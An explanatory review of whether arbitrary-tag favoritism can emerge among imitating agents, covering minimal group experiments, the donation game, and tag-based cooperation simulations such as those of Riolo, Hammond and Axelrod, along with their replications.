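# Can in-group favoritism emerge among interacting AI agents through imitation?

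## The question and the concepts it rests on

In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better than others simply because they belong to it. Psychologists have documented it in people for more than half a century, and researchers in several fields have used computer simulations to study how it could arise. The same question applies to artificial agents that interact with one another. In this literature, an agent is any program that decides how to treat others. It may be a few lines of code that follow one rule, a program that learns from reward, or a language model that reads a description of a situation and makes a choice.

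The question is whether a population of AI agents that copy one another would come to favor their own groups when nobody had built the favoritism in. An experiment supports a yes only if the agents start out treating insiders and outsiders equally on average and end up treating insiders better. The change must also shrink or vanish when the experimenter turns off copying and leaves everything else the same. Without that comparison, a bias caused by rewards, or by which agents happened to be neighbors, could be mistaken for one caused by imitation.

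### When favoritism counts as spontaneous

Favoritism is spontaneous only if the groups are arbitrary, no instruction asks for bias, and no biased data supplied it.

If red agents were more reliable partners, preferring them would be good judgment. To rule out this explanation, simulations use tags, which are visible markers with no built-in meaning, such as a color or a number, that agents can respond to. A tag may acquire meaning later. Once red agents tend to help other red agents, an agent's color predicts whom it will help, and researchers use the simulations to study how this change happens.

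The ban on instructions excludes a prompt such as "be loyal to your team". It also requires a fair set of rules for agents to choose from: help everybody, help nobody, help only agents with their own tag, and help only outsiders. If the modeler leaves out the last rule, the population will favor insiders even when agents choose at random.

In a simulation, the condition about data is easy to meet because the programmer specifies everything the agents start with. If each agent draws one of the four rules with equal odds, about a quarter favor insiders, a quarter favor outsiders, and the average bias is close to zero. A language model, by contrast, is trained on centuries of human writing about families, teams, nations and wars, and very likely on textbook accounts of the psychology experiments on group bias. If it favors its "group" when researchers run those experiments on it, it may simply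 be reproducing a pattern in that text. Removing every trace of group loyalty from the training data is hardly practical, so the useful evidence is how a model's behavior changes after it interacts with others, and whether its bias also reverses when the behavior around it does.

Psychologists face a version of the same problem, since every participant comes to the laboratory with past experience. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, recommended using experiments with meaningless groups to separate the biases that membership alone produces from those that depend on further input from the environment.

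### Help, harm and company

Suppose an agent gives 8 points to an insider and 5 to an outsider. It may be generous to insiders or mean to outsiders. Comparing these amounts with what it gives someone who belongs to neither group shows which. If it gives that person 5, it is favoring insiders, and if it gives 8, it is harming outsiders. The experiments in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* used a neutral group in this way. Of 73 people in a group called Yellow, 48 (66 percent) gave their own group more than they gave the neutral group, 22 percent gave both the same, and 12 percent gave the neutral group more.

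People seem more inclined to favor insiders than to harm outsiders. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, describe a game in which players can contribute to two pools. One raises every insider's payoff and doesn't affect outsiders. The other raises insiders' payoffs by the same amount but also takes an equal amount from each outsider. Players strongly preferred the first pool, even after a conflict between the groups.

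Preferring to interact with similar agents is different from treating them better. Suppose an agent helps everyone it meets but arranges for nine of its ten meetings to be with insiders. Insiders would receive nine times as much help in total, even though the agent is equally helpful to both groups when it meets them. Experiments that let agents choose their partners need to measure both total help and help per meeting, because a population can divide by tag without any agent treating outsiders worse when they meet.

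### The human benchmark

The standard test of favoritism without a reason is the minimal group experiment, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues introduced in 1970 and 1971. According to Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, they planned to start with groups so meaningless that no bias would appear, then add features one at a time until it did.

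The first participants were sixty-four schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group". The grouping was supposedly based on his answers, but it was random, according to *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas. Each boy then used a booklet to divide money between pairs of other participants. He knew them only by code number and group, and he could never award himself anything.

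Each page offered a fixed set of splits, chosen to distinguish between motives. In Otten's example, one option gives the insider 12 points and the outsider 11, and another gives them 11 and 9. Someone who wants the most for his own group or the most for everybody chooses the first. Only someone who cares about being ahead chooses the second, which gives the insider one point less but widens the gap from one point to two.

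Participants favored their own group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, acknowledge that fairness also guided many choices, but they found that when participants showed favoritism, they wanted a larger gap between the groups more than a larger sum. The favoritism also appeared when the experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random, so a shared taste in painting could not have been the cause.

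Tajfel and Turner explained in-group favoritism by self-esteem. They argued that people draw part of their self-image from their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others. A simulated agent that has only a strategy and a running score has no self-image. If such agents still come to favor their own group, something simpler than a need for self-esteem can produce favoritism.

That explanation has always been open to doubt, even for people. One objection is that mentioning groups hints at what the experimenter wants. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' own reports showed no shared idea of how they should behave. They added that the objection would still not explain why a faint hint prompts competition so much more easily than fairness. The essay *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes the related objection that the design removes merit, need and past contact, which people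 normally consider when they share something out, and leaves the category as almost the only thing to act on. Both objections apply at least as strongly to a language model whose prompt contains little besides a group name.

A more concrete rival explanation is that participants expected something in return. Each knew that the others were filling in booklets too, and may have favored insiders in the hope that insiders would do the same. Everett and colleagues report an experiment in which participants who were promised a fixed payment, whatever anyone else decided, showed no favoritism. In a later meta-analysis, however, the bias was 0.42 standard deviations in games where players' outcomes depend on one another and still 0.19 where they do not. Expected returns therefore explain a good part of the effect, but apparently not all of it. Everett and colleagues also describe work in which discrimination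 faded once people learned that neither group was discriminating, which suggests that participants were partly following what they guessed was the norm.

Favoritism may not require groups. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) removed them in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*. Across seven experiments, more than 1,400 participants each dealt with one other person and knew only that person's dot estimate, choice of painting or coin flip. In the three experiments that measured amounts directly, people gave 43.1 percent more money to someone whose result matched their own. In a talk on the study, *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey cautions that neither author thinks groups are unimportant. The finding still matters for work on tags, because an agent that helps whoever shares its number may be responding to sameness, without any notion of a group.

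How much of the human bias is learned is also an open question. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people and found that the strength of the bias varied substantially across cultures. Their design was less minimal than Tajfel's because it included a stage that reinforced the new groups, but such large variation is hard to explain if the bias is a fixed instinct unaffected by culture.

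### A game in which help has a price

The schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments gave away money that wasn't theirs, but in most simulations giving lowers the giver's own payoff. The simplest version is the donation game, in which one agent can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. When two agents face this choice at the same time, they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first.

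| | Other agent helps | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent earns one point more by refusing, whatever the other agent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the other refuses. Both agents therefore have reason to refuse, and both end up with 0 when they would have had 2 if both had helped. In the literature, helping is called "cooperating" and refusing is called "defecting". The game is one-shot if the two agents will never meet again, so that neither can reward or punish the other later.

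An agent with the ethnocentric strategy cooperates with agents that share its tag and defects against the rest. Because helping has a price, this agent spends less money than one that helps everyone, but more than one that helps nobody. An explanation of how favoritism spreads has to account for both the refusal to help outsiders and the generosity toward insiders, and the generosity is harder to explain.

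### Three meanings of imitation

In most simulations, to imitate is to copy the strategy of an agent that is doing well. This is payoff-biased imitation. An agent compares its own payoff with that of another, and the larger the other's lead, the likelier it is to switch. A common rule sets the probability of copying at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (their payoff − my payoff)))

where s sets how much payoffs matter. At s = 0 the agent copies on a coin flip, whatever anyone has earned. At very high s it nearly always copies an agent with a higher payoff and almost never one with a lower.

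In an example using the donation game above, three blue agents each meet two blue agents that help them and two red agents that do not. The first agent helps everyone, receiving 6 points, giving up 4 and finishing with 2. The second is ethnocentric and also receives 6, but it gives up only 2 and finishes with 4. The third helps nobody and keeps all 6. With s = 0.5, the agent that helps everyone copies the ethnocentric agent with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the reverse happens with probability 0.27, so imitation spreads favoritism between these two. But the ethnocentric agent also copies the agent that helps nobody with probability 0.73, and the agent that helps everyone does so with probability 0.88. Without some other mechanism, copying successful agents therefore leads to a population in which nobody helps. Favoritism can last only if something keeps help from reaching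 agents that never give it.

Conformity is copying what one has seen others do, regardless of the payoff they got. Because it requires no knowledge of payoffs, it can spread a habit that leaves everyone worse off. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) attributes favoritism among language-model agents to this kind of conformity. It also matters whom an agent watches. In the experiment in *Copy the In-group*, people preferred to copy members of their own minimal group.

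Imitation can also happen in training, when a developer adjusts one model's parameters until its outputs resemble another's. The trained model doesn't need to observe a partner or compare payoffs, and it keeps the learned behavior after the examples are gone. If the developer uses only the outputs of models that scored well, the procedure is close to payoff-biased imitation, except that the developer chooses which models to imitate.

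### Reading reproduction as imitation

Many simulations of favoritism contain no copying in any of these senses. Instead, agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their parents' strategies. Such models can still bear on imitation. Suppose a population stays at 100 because each newborn replaces an agent that has died. If the child of an ethnocentric neighbor replaces an agent that helped nobody, the record of strategies looks the same as if that agent had survived and adopted its neighbor's strategy. If the odds of replacement and the odds of imitation depend on payoffs in the same way, the share of each strategy follows the same equations in both cases.

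Translating inheritance into imitation assumes that an imitator can learn the whole rule a child would inherit, but an imitator sees only the other agent's acts. A blue agent that has just helped two blue agents might be following "help blue", "help my own tag" or "help everyone". An imitator can't tell which, because all three rules produce the same acts until the agent meets a red one. A red imitator that settles on "help blue" will favor outsiders. An imitator must also know how much the other agent has earned, which inheritance doesn't require. The translation fails where the population grows into empty space, because an empty place has no agent to do the imitating.

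The difference between inheritance and imitation matters most for tags. A child usually inherits its parent's tag along with its strategy, so a family of helpers keeps sharing a color, and the color remains a usable sign of who will help. An imitator normally keeps its own tag, so strategies can spread from one color to another, and color can gradually stop being a sign of who will help. A simulation that passes on tag and strategy together therefore supports a claim about imitation only if agents would copy both at once, as a newcomer might adopt a club's colors along with its habits, or if the favoritism persists when agents copy strategies without tags.

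## How arbitrary tags come to decide who gets help

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, built the best-known simulation in which agents copy a tag and a strategy together. They wanted to explain why strangers help one another. Their agents rarely meet the same partner twice, remember nothing and have no reputation, so an agent that helps can expect nothing back. An agent knows only its partner's tag.

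### Copying a tag and a tolerance

Each agent has two numbers. Its tag is a number between 0 and 1 that others can see. Its tolerance sets how different another agent's tag may be before it refuses to help. Agent A helps agent B if

|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A

An agent with a tolerance of 1 helps everybody, and one with a tolerance of 0 helps only agents with an identical tag. No setting makes an agent help those with less similar tags while refusing those with more similar ones, so the rules are biased toward favoritism from the start. The simulation can therefore show whether copying strengthens a bias, but not whether copying creates one among neutral agents.

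The population has 100 agents, which start with random tags and tolerances. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help another agent picked at random. Helping lowers its own score by 0.1 and raises the other's by 1. Each agent then compares its total score with that of one other random agent and, if the other scored higher, copies that agent's tag and tolerance. Finally, each agent has a 0.1 probability of getting a new random tag and a 0.1 probability of having its tolerance shifted by a small random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The program resets any tolerance below zero to zero. Riolo and colleagues ran 30 populations for 30,000 generations at each setting. They describe the copying step as reproduction, but add that it could equally represent learning in a fixed population.

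A round with three agents shows how the rules work. Suppose each gets one chance to help each of the other two.

| Agent | Tag | Tolerance | Helps | Cost paid | Help received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.05 | Y and Z | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Y | 0.32 | 0.01 | nobody | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Z | 0.34 | 0.03 | Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Y is the least generous agent and earns the most. If X and Z both happen to compare themselves with Y, they adopt its tag of 0.32 and its tolerance of 0.01. In the next round all three have the same tag, so they all help each other and each earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. In this model, copying a selfish agent can produce a helpful group, but only because the copiers take its tag too. If X and Z had copied only Y's tolerance, nobody would have helped anyone.

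The full simulation begins with an average tolerance of about 0.5, and agents take about 67 percent of their chances to help. Agents with low tolerance then become more common, because they receive help from more tolerant agents and give less back. In the run that Riolo and colleagues plot, the average tolerance falls to 0.020 by generation 70, and agents take 43 percent of their chances to help. By chance, small groups of agents have similar tags. Their members help one another and score well, so other agents copy them, until 75 to 80 percent of the population have tags within one another's tolerance. Averaged over all 30 runs, agents take 73.6 percent of their chances to help, although the average tolerance is only 0.019.

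Agents with such low tolerance still help each other often because almost all of them belong to the same group. Each generation, mutation gives about a tenth of the agents a new tag. Even if all the others shared one tag, both agents in a meeting would have it only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, which is close to the highest donation rate in the paper, 79.2 percent. Because copying turns most outsiders into insiders, the population doesn't split into lasting rival groups. Agents refuse to help the few outsiders that remain.

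The donation rate depends on how often agents meet. It stays below 5 percent with one or two chances to help per generation, but jumps to 74 percent with three. It also depends on how much payoff an agent gives up to help. The rate hardly changes up to a loss of 0.3, then falls to 60.1 percent at 0.4, 24.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.2 percent at 0.6. In a variant closer to payoff-biased imitation, the probability of copying another agent rose in proportion to that agent's lead. With one chance to help per generation, the donation rate was 49 percent in this variant, compared with 2 percent under the original rule.

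### Why tolerance rises and collapses

No group stays dominant for long. A dominant group's average tolerance rises from 0.010 when it first becomes dominant to 0.027 by the end of its dominance. Inside the group, a higher tolerance is barely a disadvantage, because few outsiders have tags close enough to benefit from it. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag lies within the group's tolerance but whose own tolerance is too low for it to help the group in return. It receives help from nearly everyone and gives almost none. Others copy both its tag and its tolerance, so they help one another and refuse to help the old group. The donation rate drops while the two groups compete and recovers once the new one has taken over. In the plotted run, this happened at generations 226 and 356. Sigmund and Nowak (2001) named the cycle in *Tides of tolerance*.

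To find out why tolerance rises, Traulsen and Schuster simplified the model to two tags, red and blue, and two tolerances in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*. A tolerant agent helps everybody, and an intolerant one helps only its own color, which is the ethnocentric strategy. The intolerant agent never earns less than a tolerant agent of the same color, because it receives the same help and avoids the cost c of helping whenever it meets the other color.

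When success alone determined which types spread, one color took over and the cycle never started. It appeared only after Traulsen and Schuster had a small, steady share of intolerant agents turn tolerant. In an all-red population, intolerance has no advantage because there are no blue agents to refuse, so nothing counters the switch to tolerance. But as tolerance spreads, blue agents can invade. A blue newcomer that helps only blue agents gets b from every tolerant red agent and nothing from an intolerant one, while red agents earn b − c from one another. The newcomer does better once the tolerant share of the red agents exceeds 1 − c/b, which is 90 percent when b = 1 and c = 0.1. Blue then takes over, and the same thing happens with the colors reversed. The cycle runs faster when agents turn tolerant at a higher rate.

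In the original program, mutations raise tolerance more often than they lower it because tolerance cannot fall below zero. A mutation that would push it below zero sets it to zero instead, and a mutation to an agent already at zero may change nothing. When Traulsen and Schuster reran the original simulation, 50.0 percent of tolerance mutations raised tolerance and 39.8 percent lowered it. The tolerant phases are therefore a side effect of how the program handles mutations. Copying successful agents did not produce these phases, and it ended each of them.

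### When agents with the same tag cannot refuse

More seriously, the floor at zero means that even an agent with zero tolerance must help any agent whose tag is identical to its own. In 2002 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that cooperation was therefore built into the model, since copying fills the population with identical tags. They repeated the simulation with one change, letting tolerance fall a tiny amount below zero, where an agent helped nobody. The donation rate fell from 73.6 percent to 1.48 percent.

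Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, found the same weakness when they rebuilt the program twice, independently, and then changed one rule at a time. The table shows some of their donation rates beside the original ones, in percent. In the column for ties and the last two columns, a coin flip decides which agent's traits survive when two scores are equal.

| Chances to help per generation | Original model | Ties settled by coin flip | Difference in tags must be smaller than tolerance | Tolerance fixed at zero | Small errors in copying tags |
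|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 75.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 12.1 |

The zeros come from replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than" in the rule for helping. An agent with zero tolerance can then refuse even an agent with an identical tag, and all help disappears. The next column gives the results with every tolerance fixed at zero, so that agents help only exact matches. From three chances per generation upward, they still help about as often as before, so tolerance contributes very little. Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents with different tags and found almost none, so the help did not come from agents accepting others who were merely similar.

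The published jump between two and three chances depended on how the program handled ties. In the original program, an agent that tied with another kept its own traits, and when Edmonds and Hales adopted that rule, they closely reproduced the published figures. Under the same rule, with three chances per generation, agents made no donations when tolerance was fixed at zero. No two tags match exactly at the start, so every agent scores zero, none copies another and no group can form. Tolerance therefore serves to get the first groups started in the original program.

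When agents copied tags with slight errors, the donation rate at three chances fell to 4 percent. This limits what we can learn from the model about imitation, because an agent that picks up an accent or a writing style, unlike a program copying a number, will usually get it a little wrong. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model shows something narrower than the paper's title suggests, namely that cooperation can spread if agents must help their exact matches and groups can copy their tags without error.

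Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, who created the model, replied to Roberts and Sherratt that the altered version produced far too many agents that never help. Most tolerances lie just above zero, so ordinary mutations constantly push some of them below it. With fewer such mutations, they reported, similarity could still support cooperation, though they published no donation rates for those runs. They also denied that the result was built in, pointing out that agents seldom help when meetings are rare or when helping takes a lot from the helper. That is a fair point about whether large groups form, but it doesn't answer the objection that the rules prevent agents from refusing to help within a group. Their better argument was that free riders can ruin every group without ending cooperation, provided that new groups form fast enough to replace the ruined ones.

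### What a tag has to predict

Whether a group can survive agents that refuse to help depends on who receives the help. Let p be the probability that an agent that helps receives help from its partner, and q the same probability for an agent that doesn't help. Per meeting, the helper earns pb − c on average and the other earns qb. The helper does better if

pb − c > qb, which means p − q > c/b

If b = 3 and c = 1, an agent gains from helping only if helpers' chance of receiving help is more than 33 percentage points higher than that of non-helpers. This difference measures assortment, or how much more likely helpers are than other agents to meet helpers. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that assortment between carriers of a helping trait and the help they receive is the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve.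 The biologist W. D. Hamilton's better-known rule has the same form. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* gives it as c < b × r, where r is the relatedness of giver and receiver. Relatives are likely to have inherited the same tendency to help, so an agent that helps its relatives tends to help other helpers.

A tag can do the same for unrelated agents, as long as agents with the tag are more likely to help. Suppose all red agents help other red agents, and agents of other colors neither give nor receive help. When two red agents meet, each earns 3 − 1 = 2. Agents of other colors earn nothing, so they gain by copying a red agent's color and behavior. Here p = 1 and q = 0, so p − q = 1, which is well above one third.

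Now one red agent stops helping but keeps its color, which makes it a free rider. If h is the share of red agents that still help, a red helper earns 3h − 1 on average from a meeting with another red agent, and a red free rider earns 3h. The free rider earns one point more whatever h is, because both are red and receive the same help. Among red agents, p and q are now equal, so nothing offsets the cost of helping, and payoff-biased imitation favors the free rider.

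As free riding spreads, h falls. Once it drops below one third, red helpers lose more than they gain and do worse than agents that take no part in the exchange. Agents can still see the color as easily as before, but it is no longer a reliable enough sign of who will help.

### New tags against free riders

*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) studies a population that includes free riders from the start. Each agent has one of K tags and either helps everyone with the same tag or helps nobody. Any agent can meet any other. Through payoff-biased imitation, agents copy another agent's tag and behavior together. Occasionally, an agent switches at random to a different combination of tag and behavior.

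Suppose all agents are red helpers. Eventually one becomes a red free rider, and the rest copy it until nobody helps. Then one agent becomes a blue helper by chance. It has nobody to help at first and earns the same as everyone else. If chance copying produces a few more blue helpers, they begin to help one another, outscore the red free riders and take over. In one run with 50 agents, red free riders had taken over after about 1,200 comparisons between agents, blue helpers after about 4,500, and blue free riders after about 6,000.

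Helpers are the more common type, averaged over time, if they can move to a fresh tag often enough. When random changes are rare and payoffs influence copying only weakly, the condition in a large population is

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

where u is the rate of random changes to behavior alone and v the rate of changes to behavior and tag at once. The first kind of change turns red helpers into red free riders, and the second lets a red free rider become a blue helper. If an agent is equally likely to switch to any other combination, there are K − 1 ways to change both for every way to change behavior alone, so v = (K − 1)u and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

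Traulsen and Nowak also give a short explanation. In a contest between helpers and free riders with the same tag, a helper earns b − c from another helper and −c from a free rider, while a free rider earns b from a helper and 0 from another free rider. If the two types have different tags, helpers earn b − c from one another and every other payoff is 0. With K tags, the second contest can arise K − 1 times as often as the first. Adding the payoffs in these proportions gives helpers K(b − c) − c in total and free riders b, so helpers do better under exactly the condition above. With two tags, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. With five tags, it must be more than one and a half times the cost, and with very many tags, any benefit above the cost is enough.

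Traulsen and Nowak consider equal switching rates reasonable for culture, because someone who sees that cooperation among "reds" has failed may try again under a new tag. Equal rates are much less plausible when separate genes control tag and behavior, since two rare mutations must coincide. In their genetic version, with a tag of ten binary digits and an error rate of one in a thousand per digit, the formula requires a benefit about 200 times the cost. Helpers in the model can help only those who share their tag, so it shows how favoritism can survive free riders, but not whether it would beat helping everyone.

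When separate genes control tag and behavior, helpers need another way to end up mostly among other helpers, and limited contact can provide one. Jansen and van Baalen (2006) modeled this case in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, with agents that deal mainly with their neighbors. A "beard" is biologists' shorthand for a visible sign that accompanies helping. When the link between sign and behavior was loose, free riders took over any color that became too common, but helpers survived under other colors. Tags produced high levels of cooperation even where limited contact alone would have produced none.

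Local copying also overcomes, at least in part, the objections to Riolo and colleagues' model. Spector and Klein (2006) let agents refuse to help others with their own tag, as Roberts and Sherratt had, but placed them on a ring where each could help and copy only its two nearest neighbors. The donation rate rose from about 1.5 percent to 56 percent, and to about 84 percent when they also cut the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.01. Neighbors on a ring have often copied the same agent, so a helper is likely to have helpers beside it, and a free rider soon has mostly other free riders beside it. Spector and Klein found significant levels of help even when the cost equaled the benefit. The condition p − q > c/b can't explain this, because c/b is then 1 and p − q is never greater than 1. They attribute this help to a form of kin selection in which random fluctuations also play a part.

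## Why favoring one's own tag wins on a grid of neighbors

In Spector and Klein's ring of neighbors, help went mostly to other helpers, but agents still had no rule for preferring outsiders. *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) lets agents refuse to help those with their own tag, help only outsiders, or ignore tags. New agents draw their rules at random, so any bias toward insiders has to develop during the run.

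### One period of the simulation

Each agent has a tag, which is one of four colors. Two other traits determine whether it helps agents of its own color and whether it helps agents of other colors. These two traits combine into four strategies, which ended up with very different shares of the population.

| Strategy | Toward its own color | Toward other colors | Share of agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
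| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses | 76% |
| Unconditional cooperator | helps | helps | 13% |
| Unconditional defector | refuses | refuses | 9% |
| Outsider-only cooperator | refuses | helps | 2% |

The agents occupy a 50-by-50 grid, with at most one agent in each cell. Opposite edges of the grid join, so every cell has four neighbors. The grid starts empty, and the program then repeats four steps.

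1. Immigration: one agent with random traits enters a random empty cell.
2. Interaction: the program sets every agent's chance of reproducing to 12 percent. Each pair of adjacent agents then plays the donation game once. Helping lowers an agent's own chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises its neighbor's by 3.
3. Reproduction: in random order, each agent gets one try at reproducing, with the chance it has just earned. Its offspring goes into an empty cell next to it. If all four cells are full, it has no offspring. The offspring inherits all three traits, each with a 0.5 percent chance of mutating.
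4. Death: each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying and leaving its cell empty.

The agents never move and have no memory. Hammond and Axelrod ran ten populations for 2,000 periods each and averaged the results from the last 100 periods. Chance alone would have given each strategy about a quarter of the population.

Agents took 74 percent of their opportunities to help, even though three quarters of them help only one color in four. The rate is this high because most meetings are between agents of the same color. *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (Axelrod and Hammond, 2003), an earlier account of the same program, reports that such meetings make up 79 percent of the total by the end of a run. Agents help in 90 percent of them and in only 16 percent of meetings between colors, which gives an overall rate of about 74 percent (0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.16). The gap between 90 and 16 percent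 directly measures favoritism per meeting.

The result holds across a range of parameter values. When Axelrod and Hammond halved and doubled the cost of helping, the number of colors, the mutation rate, the immigration rate and the width of the grid, the ethnocentric share stayed between 62 and 83 percent. It remained above two thirds when agents misjudged, in one meeting out of ten, whether a neighbor shared their color, and it was almost the same when the grid started full of agents with the other three strategies.

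### What tags add

To test whether agents need tags to cooperate, Hammond and Axelrod ran the same grid with agents that could not tell colors apart, and so could only help everyone or nobody. The table shows how often agents helped, in percent, with the benefit fixed at 3 points.

| | Helping costs 1 point | Helping costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see tags | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| Agents cannot see tags | 75.3 | 14.0 |

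At the normal cost of helping, agents give the same amount of help whether tags are visible or hidden. With visible tags, 89 percent of agents help their own color, compared with the 74 percent who help everyone when tags are hidden, but most of that 89 percent refuse to help other colors. At double the cost, cooperation collapses if tags are hidden. Hammond and Axelrod estimated that the cost could rise to 47 percent of the benefit without tags, and 78 percent with them, before fewer than half the agents helped either everyone or only their own color.

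Without the grid, cooperation stays rare even with tags. When agents met at random, they helped 4.6 percent of the time if they could not see colors and 14.5 percent if they could. Even with visible colors, the ethnocentric strategy stayed below a fifth of the population. Its small lead over helping everyone in a randomly mixed population comes mostly from helping fewer agents. With four equally common colors, an ethnocentric agent helps a quarter of the agents it meets, while an agent that helps only other colors helps three quarters. With two colors, both strategies help half the agents they meet, and they end up about equally rare.

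Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, removed the tags, the rule that offspring settle next to their parents, or both, and tracked cooperation over 1,000 periods. When offspring settled in random cells, cooperation never took hold, with or without tags. When they settled nearby, cooperation rose to about the same peak in both cases, then held steady if agents could see tags and declined if they could not. With a benefit of twice the cost, cooperation ended more than 40 percentage points higher with visible tags than without them. With a benefit of four times the cost, the difference was less than 10 points. These results suggest that cooperation begins because offspring settle near their parents, and that favoritism later helps maintain it when the benefit of helping is low relative to the cost.

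### Growth first, then collisions

A run has two phases. In the first, immigrants are scattered over an almost empty grid, and each successful one surrounds itself with descendants that share its color and strategy. Agents in a cluster of defectors have a 12 percent chance of reproducing and a 10 percent chance of dying, so the cluster barely grows. An agent that exchanges help with two neighbors of its own color gains 2 percentage points from each, which raises its chance of reproducing to 16 percent. Ethnocentric agents and unconditional cooperators do equally well at this stage, because both help neighbors of their own color and rarely meet agents of another.

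Which strategy leads early on therefore depends on luck. In 50 simulated worlds, unconditional cooperators dominated the early periods in 16, ethnocentric agents in another 16, and neither clearly led in the remaining 18. If every immigrant in the first 20 periods is an unconditional cooperator, that strategy gets a large head start, but the same 20 immigrants make hardly any difference if they arrive after period 100. In either case, the ethnocentric strategy takes over by about period 300.

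In *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009) found that the two leading strategies separate around period 300, when the population levels off at just under 1,600 agents. The grid fills up at about this time. Clusters of different colors now touch, and agents on either side of a border compete to fill the cells that deaths leave empty.

The payoffs at a border follow from the rules. Suppose each agent has one empty cell beside it, two neighbors from its own cluster and one from a cluster of another color. The table gives the resulting chances of reproducing, in percent, with the first agent's chance first.

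| Agents on the two sides of the border | Helping costs 1 point | Helping costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agent and unconditional cooperator | 19 and 15 | 17 and 12 |
| Ethnocentric agent and defector | 16 and 12 | 14 and 12 |
| Unconditional cooperator and defector | 15 and 15 | 12 and 15 |

In the top left case, both agents start at 12 and gain 4 from exchanging help within their clusters. The ethnocentric agent also receives 3 points from across the border without helping in return, while the unconditional cooperator loses 1 point by helping across it. The ethnocentric cluster is therefore more likely to fill the next gap. When agents cannot see tags, the only strategies are unconditional cooperation and defection, which the bottom row compares. Cooperators can hold a border against defectors when helping takes the normal 1 point from the helper, but they lose ground wherever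 the two touch when this doubles to 2, which fits the collapse from 75 to 14 percent.

Free riders can also arise inside a cluster. A blue defector born among blue ethnocentric agents receives their help because it shares their color. With three such neighbors, its chance of reproducing is 12 + 3 × 3 = 21 percent, compared with 18 percent for an ethnocentric agent in the same position, so at first its descendants spread faster than anyone else's. But as they multiply, they become one another's neighbors and stop receiving help. A red ethnocentric cluster can then push them back like any other defectors. Hammond and Axelrod point out that a defector in a helpful cluster has more children than an ethnocentric agent there, but ethnocentric agents have more grandchildren on average. The color overrun by free riders loses territory to the others, much as new tags replaced overrun ones in Traulsen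 and Nowak's model, except that here the replacements come from neighboring clusters.

Two explanations of why ethnocentric agents win follow from the border table. They may exploit unconditional cooperators directly, or they may be better at containing defectors. Shultz and colleagues tested these explanations by removing strategies from the simulation. With ethnocentric agents removed, unconditional cooperators dominated the other two strategies about as thoroughly as ethnocentric agents did with unconditional cooperators removed. This counts against the second explanation, which predicts that unconditional cooperators would do badly against defectors even without ethnocentric agents around.

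Shultz and colleagues also found that, after the grid had filled, the average numbers of ethnocentric agents and unconditional cooperators moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.992. Accounting for the number of defectors did not change this. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because, once the total population is constant and the other two strategies are rare, any gain for one leading strategy must come largely from the other, whatever the cause. The runs that left out some strategies are more convincing because they change which strategies compete.

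They do not explain, however, why cooperation also declined after the grid filled in Kaznatcheev and Shultz's runs without tags, which contained no ethnocentric agents to exploit anybody. Kaznatcheev and Shultz therefore revised the first explanation, arguing that unconditional cooperators decline in a crowded world because they cannot avoid exploitation, while ethnocentric agents maintain their numbers by living partly off the cooperators' help. The two explanations are compatible if we consider the payoffs. Unconditional cooperators cope well with defectors when helping takes little from the helper, and ethnocentric agents are then their main problem, but defectors alone can cause their decline when helping takes a lot.

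When all four strategies compete, ethnocentric agents outnumber unconditional cooperators by roughly five to one, even though a grid with only unconditional cooperators supports more agents (about 1,707) than one with only ethnocentric agents (about 1,615). An agent that refuses to cooperate with outsiders gains an advantage over its neighbors, but all agents would reproduce more if none of them refused.

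### A color that stands for a family

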